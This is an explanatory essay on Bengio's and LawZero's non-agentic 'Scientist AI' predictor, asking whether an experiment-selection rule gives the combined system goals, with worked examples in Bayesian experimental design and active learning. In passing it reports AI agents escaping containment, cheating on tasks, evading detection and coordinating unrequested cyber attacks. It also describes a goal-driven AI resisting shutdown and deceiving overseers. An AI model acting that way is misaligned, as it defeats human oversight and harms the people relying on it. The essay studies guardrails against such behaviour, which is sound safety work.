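# Whether Choosing Experiments Gives a Goal-Free AI Predictor Goals

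## The design: a predictor, a selection rule and a person who asks

In AI safety research, a predictor is a trained model that only takes a question and returns a probability. Asked whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for example, it might return 0.4. It sends no messages, operates no equipment and keeps no memory of earlier questions. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, has argued since 2023 that very capable AI should take roughly this form, because he considers capable systems with goals of their own a danger to humanity. He calls the design Scientist AI, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal, is building it.

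Besides probabilities, science needs someone or something to decide which experiment to run next. This decision matters most when few experiments can be run. Zitnik points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that in mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost, so a program can generate many candidates and keep the best. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each result settles only part of the question. Zitnik proposes that scientists choose the experiments while AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

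A different arrangement uses a selection rule, a procedure that chooses an experiment based on the predictor's probabilities. The rule is fixed if people wrote it and learned if a computer trained it. The experiments it can choose from are called the candidate set. The predictor, the rule and whatever carries out the chosen experiment make up a combined system. The predictor alone may have no goals, but it is less clear whether the combined system has any and, if it does, whose they are.

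### Theories and probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Scientist AI into two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A theory's posterior is its probability given the data. It equals the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the theories sum to one. The prior favours simple theories. It halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The likelihood is the probability that the theory assigns to the observed data.

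Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure in mice, and there are two equally simple theories of how: it widens the blood vessels, or it slows the heart. Each theory starts with a probability of one half. Researchers then find that the pressure falls within a minute, a result that had a 60% chance under the vessel theory and a 20% chance under the heart theory. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the result gives 0.30 and 0.10. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the posterior over theories, which is 0.75 for the vessel theory and 0.25 for the heart theory.

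Now someone asks whether the pressure would still fall in mice whose heart rate a pacemaker holds steady. The chance is 90% if the vessel theory is true and 10% if the heart theory is true. The predictor returns the weighted average, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

No computer could list every theory in a real science, so the plan is to train neural networks to approximate these quantities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that researchers have so far tried the relevant methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models. They value the averaging for safety as well as accuracy. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the average shows a substantial risk. A network trained in the ordinary way may settle on the other explanation and estimate almost no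 risk.

### One cycle of research

The same authors describe scientific discovery as a cycle that starts with data. The world model uses the data to form competing theories. The inference machine then estimates what would happen in each candidate experiment if a given theory were true. An experiment is informative if its result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and the selection rule picks experiments that score well on this measure. People run or simulate the chosen experiment, the result is added to the data, and the cycle repeats.

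In the blood pressure case, suppose the candidate set contains two experiments. One repeats the first trial's measurements in more mice, under conditions where both theories give the same odds for every result, so it cannot help distinguish them. The other is the pacemaker trial, where the theories' predictions differ sharply. A rule that ranks experiments by expected information gain therefore picks the pacemaker trial. A technician fits the pacemakers and gives the drug. If the pressure falls, the probability of the vessel theory rises from 0.75 to about 0.96. If it does not, that probability drops to 0.25 and the heart theory becomes the more probable one.

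Real sets of candidate experiments are far too large to list, so the 2025 plan calls for a separately trained generator to produce candidates. Whether the candidates are listed or generated, the system computes which experiments would be informative, and a person carries them out. If a robotic laboratory replaced that person, the arrangement could become a closed loop, in which results return to the predictor and shape the next choice without anyone deciding in between.

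### Why answering seems safer than acting

The argument for an AI that only answers questions starts from the risks of one that acts. In *AI Scientists*, the blog post that launched the proposal, Bengio gives the example of an AI with the goal of curing cancer. It may adopt a subgoal, such as disrupting a molecular pathway that tumours use to evade the immune system. In the first version of the post, he added that disrupting the pathway might also have the unforeseen effect of preventing human reproduction. Some subgoals serve almost any goal. An AI can't cure cancer if people switch it off, so a capable one with that goal has a reason to prevent this, and perhaps to deceive the people who might do it.

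More recent events give the argument some support. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio reviews incidents from the preceding months in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated on cyber attacks nobody had asked for.

A predictor differs from such agents first in how it is trained. Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train agents, rewards a system for results, and the system can raise its reward by changing the world. The Scientist AI's training changes only the numbers inside the model, to make its answers fit a fixed body of data better. The prior and the data determine one correct probability for each well-posed question, so a perfectly trained predictor cannot adjust its answer to influence what happens. A real predictor only approximates that probability. LawZero calls the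 central safeguard consequence-invariant training, which means that training never rewards or penalises the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. The predictor may still forecast those effects. A weather model can forecast a flood without any stake in whether the flood comes, and the hope is that a far more general model can forecast human affairs in the same way.

However, the predictor's answers reach people who act on them. A published election forecast can shift votes, an effect that researchers call performative prediction. The 2025 paper also warns that a system trained to maximise its long-run accuracy could do well by making the world easier to predict.

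### Agency and its three pillars

Bengio and colleagues (2025) explain what a predictor lacks by defining agency in terms of three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. In their account, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully paralysed but has a working mind, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

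Most of the argument depends on the third pillar, goal-directedness. An agent is goal-directed if it favours one state of the world over another when nothing else separates the two. The paper calls this breaking "an a priori symmetry", because the two states ranked equally before the agent preferred one. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. The rules of chess don't make a win for White better than a win for Black, so the preference has to come from somewhere else.

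Bengio and colleagues' contrasting case is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, trained by log likelihood, so its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. If 30% of medical scans of a certain kind show a tumour, the classifier scores best by answering 0.30, the frequency in the data. If its designers count every tumour twice in the scoring, the best answer rises to 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. They would say that this second classifier has a preference. It has no plans and can only print numbers, but those numbers favour one class because its designers wanted them to.

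With language models, a goal can also be added after training. A model that has only learned the statistics of human text is not goal-directed by this definition. But if a program writes a goal into the model's input at every turn, the model will produce what a person with that goal would probably have written, and the resulting system can behave much like an agent.

The authors hold that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one would prevent most of them. Their design keeps intelligence, aims to eliminate goal-directedness, and restricts affordances to outputting probabilities. They deliberately limit two pillars for redundancy. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's later non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make the more modest claim that removing any one pillar "substantially reduces" the risk. This seems easier to defend, since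 all three pillars come in degrees.

### Scaffold and guardrail

A predictor cannot do anything useful by itself. Ordinary program code, called a scaffold, asks it questions and acts on the answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) assign the scaffold whatever agency the whole system needs, such as running searches or choosing among possible outputs. They require every such choice to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

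One part of the scaffold is the guardrail, a check that blocks an output or action whose predicted probability of harm is too high. People first name the harmful event. The scaffold then uses the predictor to estimate how likely that event is if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The 2026 paper compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the chance of harm is 1% when the answer is withheld and 3% when it is released, the log-odds rise by about 1.1. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would withhold the answer. For the research cycle, the 2025 paper proposes the same kind of check to stop dangerous or unethical experiments before anyone runs them.

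The guardrail is therefore sensitive to consequences by design, which the predictor is not supposed to be. The design as a whole contains a preference about how the world turns out, but that preference is in code that people can read rather than in the trained network. A fixed rule for choosing experiments would also be in readable code.

### From the 2023 post to the 2026 papers

Bengio published the first version of *AI Scientists* on 7 May 2023. In it, people could ask the system to suggest experiments, but they would decide whether to act on the suggestions, and the system would not have the pursuit of knowledge as a goal. In the stricter version now on his website, he models the AI on "ideal non-experimental scientists" and compares it to a physicist who never does an experiment. He also separates the network that generates theories, which he calls the "AI Scientist", from the one that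 answers questions. He calls the second network the "AI Agent" because people can act on its answers or ask it how to reach a goal.

The February 2025 paper instead includes question answering in the non-agentic Scientist AI. It also adds experimental design, which it presents as a way to do scientific discovery without reinforcement learning agents. The change matters because the question-answering network does the same arithmetic under either name, and the only difference is how much of its use is counted as part of the system.

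Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*. The Scientist AI will first act as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

LawZero has set out the theory in two texts, an overview and a formal paper. In the overview, Fornasiere and colleagues describe a generator that is free to propose hypotheses and arguments and a neutral estimator that judges them. The formal paper, whose current version dates from July 2026, gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions hold. The proposals treat experiments differently. The 2025 paper derives them from the system's own probabilities, the overview describes a system that does not seek them, and the formal paper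 leaves them to audited code or to people.

### Two answers

One view is that the goals remain with the person who asks. A scientist picks the disease to study, approves the candidate set and decides whether to run the top-ranked experiment. The predictor supplies numbers, and the rule does arithmetic on them. Bengio and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2026, separating the question of who acts from that of which component has to stay honest. On this view, the remaining danger lies largely with the people in charge, which was an early complaint about the proposal. The *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"*, on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, likens the idea to older proposals for "tool AI" and "oracle AI", and objects that a tool can still do a lot of harm in the wrong hands.

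The rival answer is that the combined system is an agent whatever its parts are. A laboratory lets the system act in ways the predictor could not, and a rule that ranks experiments resembles a preference. The 2026 safety argument does not rule this out, because it covers a single predictor and not agentic scaffolds around it. The 2025 paper describes how a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user's program repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answers, and includes the new observations in the next question. A research cycle run by a fixed rule works in much the same way. The main difference is that it asks which experiment would be most informative, and the two rival answers differ on whether finding that experiment counts as a goal.

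## How a fixed rule picks an experiment from probabilities

A fixed selection rule is a short calculation that returns the name of one experiment, usually with a score for every candidate. Statisticians had the most common version long before anyone proposed a Scientist AI. Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) took a measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's work on communication and used it to compare experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. An experiment's score depends on what people knew beforehand, so the same experiment can score high for one laboratory and zero for another.

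### From questions to scores

Take the blood pressure drug again, before any results are in. Theory A is the vessel theory, theory B is the heart theory, and each has a probability of one half. The candidate set contains three experiments:

- Experiment 1 compares old and young mice. A positive result means that the drug works better in the old ones.
- Experiment 2 is the pacemaker trial. A positive result means that the pressure still falls.
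- Experiment 3 is a urine test for salt loss, a possible side effect that is equally likely under both theories.

The scaffold first questions the predictor. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, each question is a statement that may be true or false. One statement here would be "if theory A is true and we run the pacemaker trial, the pressure will fall". The rule needs the probability of a statement like this for every pairing of a theory with an experiment, plus the current probability of each theory, which makes eight numbers in this case. None of the questions is about which experiment would be best.

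The rule then works out how uncertain researchers would be after each possible result. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for theories with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Two equally likely theories give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards, with each result weighted by its probability:

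Expected information gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

For the pacemaker trial, the overall chance of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A positive result would raise the probability of theory A to 0.9, and a negative one would lower it to 0.1. Either result would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.53 bits. The same steps give the other two rows of the table.

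| Experiment | Chance of a positive result if A is true | Chance of a positive result if B is true | Expected uncertainty afterwards | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Old and young mice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 2. Pacemaker trial | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 3. Urine test | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The rule picks the pacemaker trial. The choice depends only on the order of the scores. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat and the top score becomes 0.37, but the order stays the same. Loredo's *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* (2004) gives a version of Lindley's rule that leaves out H(now). This doesn't change the order either, because H(now) is the same for every candidate.

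All three experiments have a 50% chance of a positive result, so a rule that only looked for surprising results would rate them equally. Their scores differ because the rule used here also considers how much knowing the true theory would help predict the result. The score equals the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if someone already knew which theory was true. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of several equivalent forms of the same quantity. Knowing the true theory would make the pacemaker trial's result much easier to predict. It would not help at all with the urine test, which therefore scores 1 − 1 = 0.

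These sums are easy because each experiment has only two possible results. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that when there are many, the gain usually can't be computed exactly. One common way to estimate it is to draw a theory at random, simulate a result under it, and draw many more theories to estimate how likely that result was overall. The estimate of the gain is biased for any finite number of these further draws. It also varies from run to run, so a rule that uses it may pick a different experiment the second time if two candidates score nearly the same.

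### Rules that look for good results

Not every selection rule seeks knowledge. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces two kinds of automated laboratory back to two machines. Adam studied what genes do in yeast, and it selected experiments that would discriminate between competing hypotheses. Eve searched for drugs, with more emphasis on optimisation. Optimisation calls for a different kind of score. Researchers call the score an acquisition function in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best option in few trials. Two standard examples are:

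Expected improvement = the average of max(0, result − best result so far)

Upper confidence bound = predicted mean + κ × standard deviation

The number κ is for people to choose. A larger κ gives more credit to candidates whose results are uncertain.

Suppose the best drug so far lowers blood pressure by 10 points, and a laboratory can test one of three new compounds. Each compound has two possible effects, which are equally likely.

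| Compound | Possible fall in pressure | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound (κ = 1) | Information about the compound's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 or 13 points | 2 | 13 | 1 bit |
| Y | 2 or 18 points | 4 | 18 | 1 bit |
| Z | 0 or 8 points | 0 | 8 | 1 bit |

Both acquisition functions select Y because it might be far better than anything else. If κ is 0.2, the upper confidence bound instead selects the safer X, by 12.2 to 11.6. A rule that scored compounds only by how much testing them would reveal about their effects would rate all three equally, including Z, which cannot beat the existing drug.

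Suppose instead that the laboratory is developing a painkiller and wants to disturb blood pressure as little as possible. Improvement now means a smaller fall, so the expected improvements become 0 for X, 4 for Y and 6 for Z, and the rule selects Z. The information scores remain 1 bit each. The formula for expected improvement therefore explicitly includes a preference, in the sense that Bengio and colleagues gave the word in 2025, since it ranks one effect above another only because someone wanted it to. Expected information gain includes no preference between results, so swapping the positive and negative results in the A/B example would leave all three gains unchanged.

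The rule does rank knowing above not knowing. Bernardo showed in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) that maximising expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, a numerical score for how good an outcome is, averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probabilities.

A knowledge-seeking rule can also serve a preference through the question people give it. Rainforth and colleagues note that the unknown quantity may be the optimum of a function, such as the strongest of several compounds. If Y lowers the pressure by 18 points, Y is the strongest of the three. If Y lowers it by only 2, X is the strongest. Testing Y would therefore show which compound is strongest and gain 1 bit, while testing X or Z would gain nothing. The rule selects Y, as expected improvement did. It scores both possible results the same, but the person who posed the question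 wants a strong drug.

### What people decide before the rule runs

Before a rule based on information gain can run, people have to settle which question to resolve, which theories to consider, which experiments are candidates, what each experiment costs and when to stop. The rule is therefore less neutral than it may look.

Changing the question alone can reverse the ranking. Suppose a doctor does not care how the drug works but needs to know whether it makes the body lose salt. The chance of this is one half under either theory, and the urine test gives the right answer 90% of the time. The pacemaker trial and the comparison of old and young mice give no information about salt loss, so both now score 0, while the urine test scores 0.53 bits. The rule now picks the urine test, which previously ranked last, although the predictor's probabilities and the formula have not changed.

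If the doctor wants to know both how the drug works and whether it causes salt loss, the pacemaker trial and the urine test tie at 0.53 bits. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to use auditable criteria, which would then have to include one for breaking ties.

The choice of experiment also depends on which theories the researchers list, though this is harder to notice. Suppose they have overlooked theory C, that the drug lowers blood pressure by making the kidneys excrete salt. Under this theory, a positive result has a probability of 0.5 in the comparison of old and young mice and 0.9 in both the pacemaker trial and the urine test. The pacemaker trial then comes out positive. A system given only theories A and B raises the probability of A to 0.9 and recommends repeating the pacemaker trial, for an expected gain of 0.21 bits. The urine test still has an expected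 gain of 0. If the researchers had included theory C from the start, with the same initial probability as the others, A and C would now each have a probability of 0.47. The system would instead recommend the urine test, with an expected gain of 0.15 bits, over repeating the pacemaker trial, with 0.12.

Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of the theories under consideration matches reality. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) notes that updated probabilities then become unreliable or biased. Rainforth and colleagues consider the problem especially serious in experimental design, where the flawed model both interprets the data and selects which data to collect. They warn that the process can keep selecting similar experiments and produce a poor dataset.

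One partial remedy, from Abdulsamad and colleagues, treats the choice of experiment as a game against an opponent who may distort the model within a fixed limit. Their method then gives less weight to each result by raising its probability under each theory to a power α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a positive pacemaker trial would move theory A from 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0.9. Someone has to choose α before seeing the data, which adds another human decision. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) modifies the standard rule differently. Its version can match the standard rule when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong.

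People also choose how to measure information, and there is no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure (Ginebra, 2007, *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*). For example, a laboratory might measure an experiment by how much it improves the chance of naming the right theory. When theory A has a probability of 0.9, comparing old and young mice still has an expected gain of about 0.01 bits. But even a negative result would leave A much more probable than any other theory, so the experiment has no value by the laboratory's measure.

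Besides money, the costs of an experiment can include time, labour and materials, which Abdulsamad and colleagues mention, and harm to animals. Even when everyone agrees on the costs, the choice of experiment can depend on how the formula uses them. Suppose comparing old and young mice costs $100 and the pacemaker trial costs $5,000. A rule that divides gain by cost selects the comparison, which gives 0.29 bits per $1,000, while the trial gives only 0.11. A rule that values each bit at $20,000 and subtracts the cost selects the trial, which is then worth about $5,600, while the comparison is worth about $480.

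Some experiments are too dangerous to run at all. A guardrail blocks these, but people have to define what counts as harm, a question that Bengio and colleagues (2026) call very difficult and do not resolve. The guardrail may also withhold a probability that the rule needs, in which case LawZero's scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". The designers have to decide whether the rule then drops that experiment or refers it to a person.

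The rule can only choose from the candidates it has. If nobody had thought of the pacemaker trial, the rule would have chosen the comparison of old and young mice, with a gain of 0.03 bits, and its output would not have shown that a much better experiment existed.

The rule's choice also depends on whether it scores experiments singly or in groups. Suppose the question is whether two mice carry the same variant of a gene, when each mouse is equally likely to have either of two variants. Testing one mouse gives no information about the answer, but testing both gives one bit. A rule that scores one experiment at a time would therefore choose any experiment worth 0.01 bits over either test. *CO-BED* (2023) describes a common alternative, which is to score a whole batch of experiments together. Later choices in the batch then cannot take account of earlier results. Rainforth and colleagues favour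 training a neural network to plan several steps ahead, which replaces the fixed rule with a learned one.

Finally, someone has to decide when to stop. Suppose independent runs of the pacemaker trial keep coming out positive. Theory A has a probability of 0.9 after one positive result and about 0.99 after two. The expected gain from the next run falls from 0.53 bits at the start to 0.21 after one positive result and 0.03 after two, but it never reaches zero, so the formula alone gives no reason to stop. A laboratory that stops when the next run is expected to gain less than 0.1 bits needs two positive results, while one that requires 99.9% certainty needs four.

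The right threshold depends on what people will do with the answer. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) makes this dependence explicit for software agents that gather information before completing a task. It treats stopping as one of the agent's options and scores information by how much it is expected to reduce the uncertainty that matters for the decision. A separate part of the model specifies which final outcomes matter. Lindley's measure has no such part, so its users have to make that judgement when they set the threshold.

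### What is transparent and what is not

People can read the formula and the code that applies it. In the A/B example, anyone with the eight probabilities can repeat the sums on a calculator and confirm that the pacemaker trial should come first. They can also test how far the choice depends on each number. If the other experiments' numbers stay the same, the pacemaker trial keeps its lead unless its two probabilities, now 0.9 and 0.1, come as close together as 0.6 and 0.4.

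The code doesn't show where the eight probabilities come from. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expected the system's theories to be readable but its direct answers to remain generally uninterpretable. They compared these answers to a physicist's quick intuitions about flowing water, which the physicist may be unable to put into words. They plan to let users ask for increasingly detailed explanations. These could help people judge whether a probability is reasonable, although a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that the number is right. For large candidate sets, the plan also uses a neural network to estimate the information gain, so people could no longer check that calculation by hand.

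Bengio and colleagues (2026) accept that even an honest predictor can give wrong probabilities, for example when data are scarce or the prior is poor. If it returned 0.55 and 0.45 for the pacemaker trial instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected gain would drop to 0.007 bits. The rule would then pick the comparison of old and young mice, even though an auditor would find no error in the code.

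## What is lost if nothing in the system chooses experiments

The simplest way to stop a selection rule from bringing in goals is to leave it out. Fornasiere and colleagues take this approach in LawZero's 2026 overview. Their Scientist AI performs no experiments and has no desire to understand more than it can deduce from past data. A note to their conclusion describes two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A scientist would look for an experiment to separate them, but the system "rests in that ambiguity" and averages over both. It has no drive to resolve the uncertainty by intervening in the world, and users have no way to give it one.

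In the blood pressure case, before any results are in, such a system would put the chance that the pressure still falls in the pacemaker trial at 0.5. That answer is honest, and asking again won't change it. It may be enough for a guardrail, because the average still gives weight to a dangerous explanation, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know how the drug works. How much is lost without experiments therefore depends on what people want to find out. Fornasiere and colleagues don't recommend this detachment for human science, and they point out that informative experiments can do harm.

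### The price in measurements

Suppose a drug never works below a certain dose and always works above it, and the possible doses run from 0 to 1. A researcher who can choose doses tests 0.5 first. If the drug works, the threshold is lower, and if it fails, the threshold is higher. The researcher then tests the middle of the remaining half. Each test halves the range that could contain the threshold, so after ten tests it is 1/1,024 wide. If every threshold was equally likely at the start, a rule based on expected information gain would pick the same doses, because each of these tests yields one bit, the most a test with two outcomes can yield on average.

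Now suppose the doses are random, as they might be in old patient records. Only the nearest dose on each side of the threshold matters. With n random doses, the gap between those two averages about 2/n, so it takes about 2,000 patients to bring the average gap down to 0.001, and about 4,700 to be 95% confident that the gap is that small. An evenly spaced grid, fixed in advance, would take 999 doses, so most of the saving comes from letting each result determine the next test. The difference also grows with precision, since narrowing the gap to one millionth takes 20 chosen doses or about two million random ones.

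Machine learning researchers call it active learning when the learner chooses its examples and passive learning when it doesn't. According to the general result for thresholds in *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023), a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples to reach an error of ε, while an active learner needs on the order of log(1/ε).

Laboratories have found large savings too. King, Whelan and colleagues built a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them (*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, 2004). Its method of choosing experiments cost a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tried a similar approach on simulated data from a 1,515-gene model of a bacterium, and cut the cost of nutrients by 90% compared with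 random selection (*Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, 2025).

The typical saving is smaller. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed laboratories where software selects the experiments and robots run them. The software reached its target in a median of 6 times fewer experiments than the comparison method, with a range from 1.3 to 100. The comparison was usually with random sampling, which few scientists would use, so the figure probably overstates what a laboratory loses when a person chooses the experiments instead. Most of these projects were also looking for a better material rather than the right theory.

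### Causes and effects

Finding a threshold from random data takes many observations, and for some causal questions no amount of passive data helps. Suppose half of all mice in a population have high blood pressure, half have a high level of some hormone, and the two measurements agree in 80% of the mice. The hormone may raise the pressure, or the pressure may raise the hormone. Both theories can predict exactly the same population, with 40% of mice high on both measures, 40% low on both and 10% in each mixed group. Every new mouse then has the same likelihood under either theory, so if each theory starts with a probability of one half, it still has that probability after a million mice.

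A researcher now injects the hormone into 20 mice picked at random. If the hormone raises the pressure, about 16 should have high pressure. If the influence runs the other way, the injection doesn't affect the pressure, and about 10 should. A count of 16 would raise the probability of the first theory from 0.5 to about 0.98.

This example leaves out a third possibility, that something else drives both the hormone and the pressure. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, also assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the data. They prove that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are then enough to find all the causal relations among N variables, if researchers can randomise any number of variables at once and collect enough data each time. For 1,024 variables, that is 11 experiments, including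 one in which researchers only observe.

The schedule of experiments does not depend on the results. The first experiment randomises half of the variables, and later ones split the groups further. For causal questions like these, a passive system's main handicap is that nobody intervenes. A list of interventions written in advance would remove much of that handicap, although somebody would have to write the list.

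According to *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (2021), passive data can settle the direction of causation if researchers assume a particular form for the noise or the relationship. With three variables, the pattern of correlations can also reveal the direction. If two unrelated variables each correlate with a third, and become related to each other once the third is held fixed, Eberhardt and colleagues' assumptions imply that the third is their common effect.

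A predictor trained on the scientific literature also has the results of other people's interventions. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network only to imitate an expert. The expert intervened on each of five variables in turn, then used the results to maximise one of the variables. In tests, the network intervened to find causal links that appeared in none of its training examples, then used them. Passive training can therefore teach a system how to experiment, but the system must still experiment to find new causal links.

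### When choosing helps little

The halving trick works because each test rules out half of the possibilities. Price and Zhou (2023) note in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* that active learning needs exponentially fewer examples for some problems but offers little or no improvement for others. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds is active and the others give no clue to which one it is. Each failed test rules out only one compound, so finding the active one takes about 500 tests on average in any order.

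Ai and colleagues prove that if every chosen experiment is certain to rule out at least a share φ of the remaining hypotheses, an active learner needs at most ε/(ε + φ) times as many experiments as a passive one, plus a constant. For an error ε of 5%, the factor is about 0.09 when φ is one half and 0.83 when φ is 1%.

Noise can also remove most of the benefit. Suppose the drug works in 51% of animals just above the threshold and 49% just below it. Halving leads the researcher to those doses, where one test gives only about 0.0003 bits. Zhu and Nowak, in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022), call this kind of behaviour "noise-seeking". They restore the exponential saving by letting the learner decline to answer questions that are nearly coin flips, with a penalty slightly smaller than that for a random guess.

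*Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) cites earlier proofs that active learning cannot, in general, do much better than passive learning when nothing is assumed about the labels. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, has since proved that active learning always helps to some extent. The main term in the number of labels shrinks by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule, so the saving can be large if that rule is wrong 2% of the time but is modest if it is wrong 40% of the time.

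A poor model can make chosen data worse than random data. Suppose the drug works only between doses of 0.3 and 0.6, but the researcher assumes a single threshold. The first test, at 0.5, succeeds. The search then moves down, settles on 0.3 and never tries a dose above 0.5, so the researcher concludes that all doses above 0.3 work. Of 1,000 random doses, about 400 would lie above 0.6, and all of them would fail.

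Choosing experiments also matters less once data are plentiful and varied. Adesiji and colleagues found that its advantage over random sampling peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable variable and then declined. If a laboratory will test most of the possibilities anyway, the order of the tests makes little difference.

### Gwern's argument and Barak's reply

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that act will outcompete those that only answer questions, partly because they are faster and partly because they learn better. He reasons that an agent can always refrain from acting, so if it has enough data to learn when to stop acting, it can match any passive system and do better wherever acting helps. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) gives a similar argument formally, showing that an active learner never needs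 more labels than a passive one because it can always request labels for the same examples.

Gwern also argues that the data has gaps. Human experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records seldom show what happens after one, and collecting more records in the same way mostly adds similar examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human moves and reached superhuman strength only after playing against itself. He concedes that systems with more freedom to choose are harder to build, can take much more computation and sometimes need more data.

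An experiment with Atari games suggests that good data may not be enough for a system to learn well. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one network played while a second network of identical design learned from the first one's experience, and the second generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two rated different moves best in more than 75% of situations, averaged over 57 games. Since both had the same data, a likely explanation is that the player's errors get corrected when it acts on them, while the passive network never tries the moves it overrates. This evidence is about learning to play games, though, which is a different task from estimating probabilities, as a predictor does.

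Several of Gwern's examples also need no agent. He cites medical trials that stop early once the evidence is strong enough, and experimental designs that take more measurements where estimates are poor. Statisticians wrote the rules for both by hand. These examples make a stronger case for choosing data, which a fixed rule can do, than for training a system to act.

In his post *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model trained to predict text to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter. He thinks the model can lend intelligence to a person or an AI agent in the same way. Replying to Gwern in the discussion under the post in 2023, he accepted that agents are useful and that people would build them, but claimed that most of their capability comes from prediction on static data. His reason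 was that nobody could run trillions of training steps if each had to wait for an action and a reward. He put prediction's share of the computation at 99.9%. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that such a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes people to do it.

Barak's percentage is out of date. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers relied mainly on scaling up text prediction from 2018 to 2023, then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, so 18 months of gains came from later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 predict unseen text about equally well, but GPT-4o has a capability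 score of 127 and o3 has 149, and much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that for at least one coding model, Cursor's Composer 1.5, reinforcement learning took more computation than the original text prediction.

Gwern was therefore right that leading developers would train their models to act. Barak's broader point has proved more accurate than his number. These models still start from a network trained on static data, and Lorica notes that reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity skills still improve along with prediction.

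### Who could do the choosing

Gwern's argument from speed is weaker in a laboratory than in the financial markets he uses as an example. If a person accounts for half the time a trading decision takes, removing that person can double the speed. If an experiment takes two weeks and a person spends an hour choosing it, removing the person saves about 0.3% of the time. The saving would be larger in robotic laboratories that run many short experiments. But Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that even automation can't make cells grow faster. It also predicts that AI agents will propose ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

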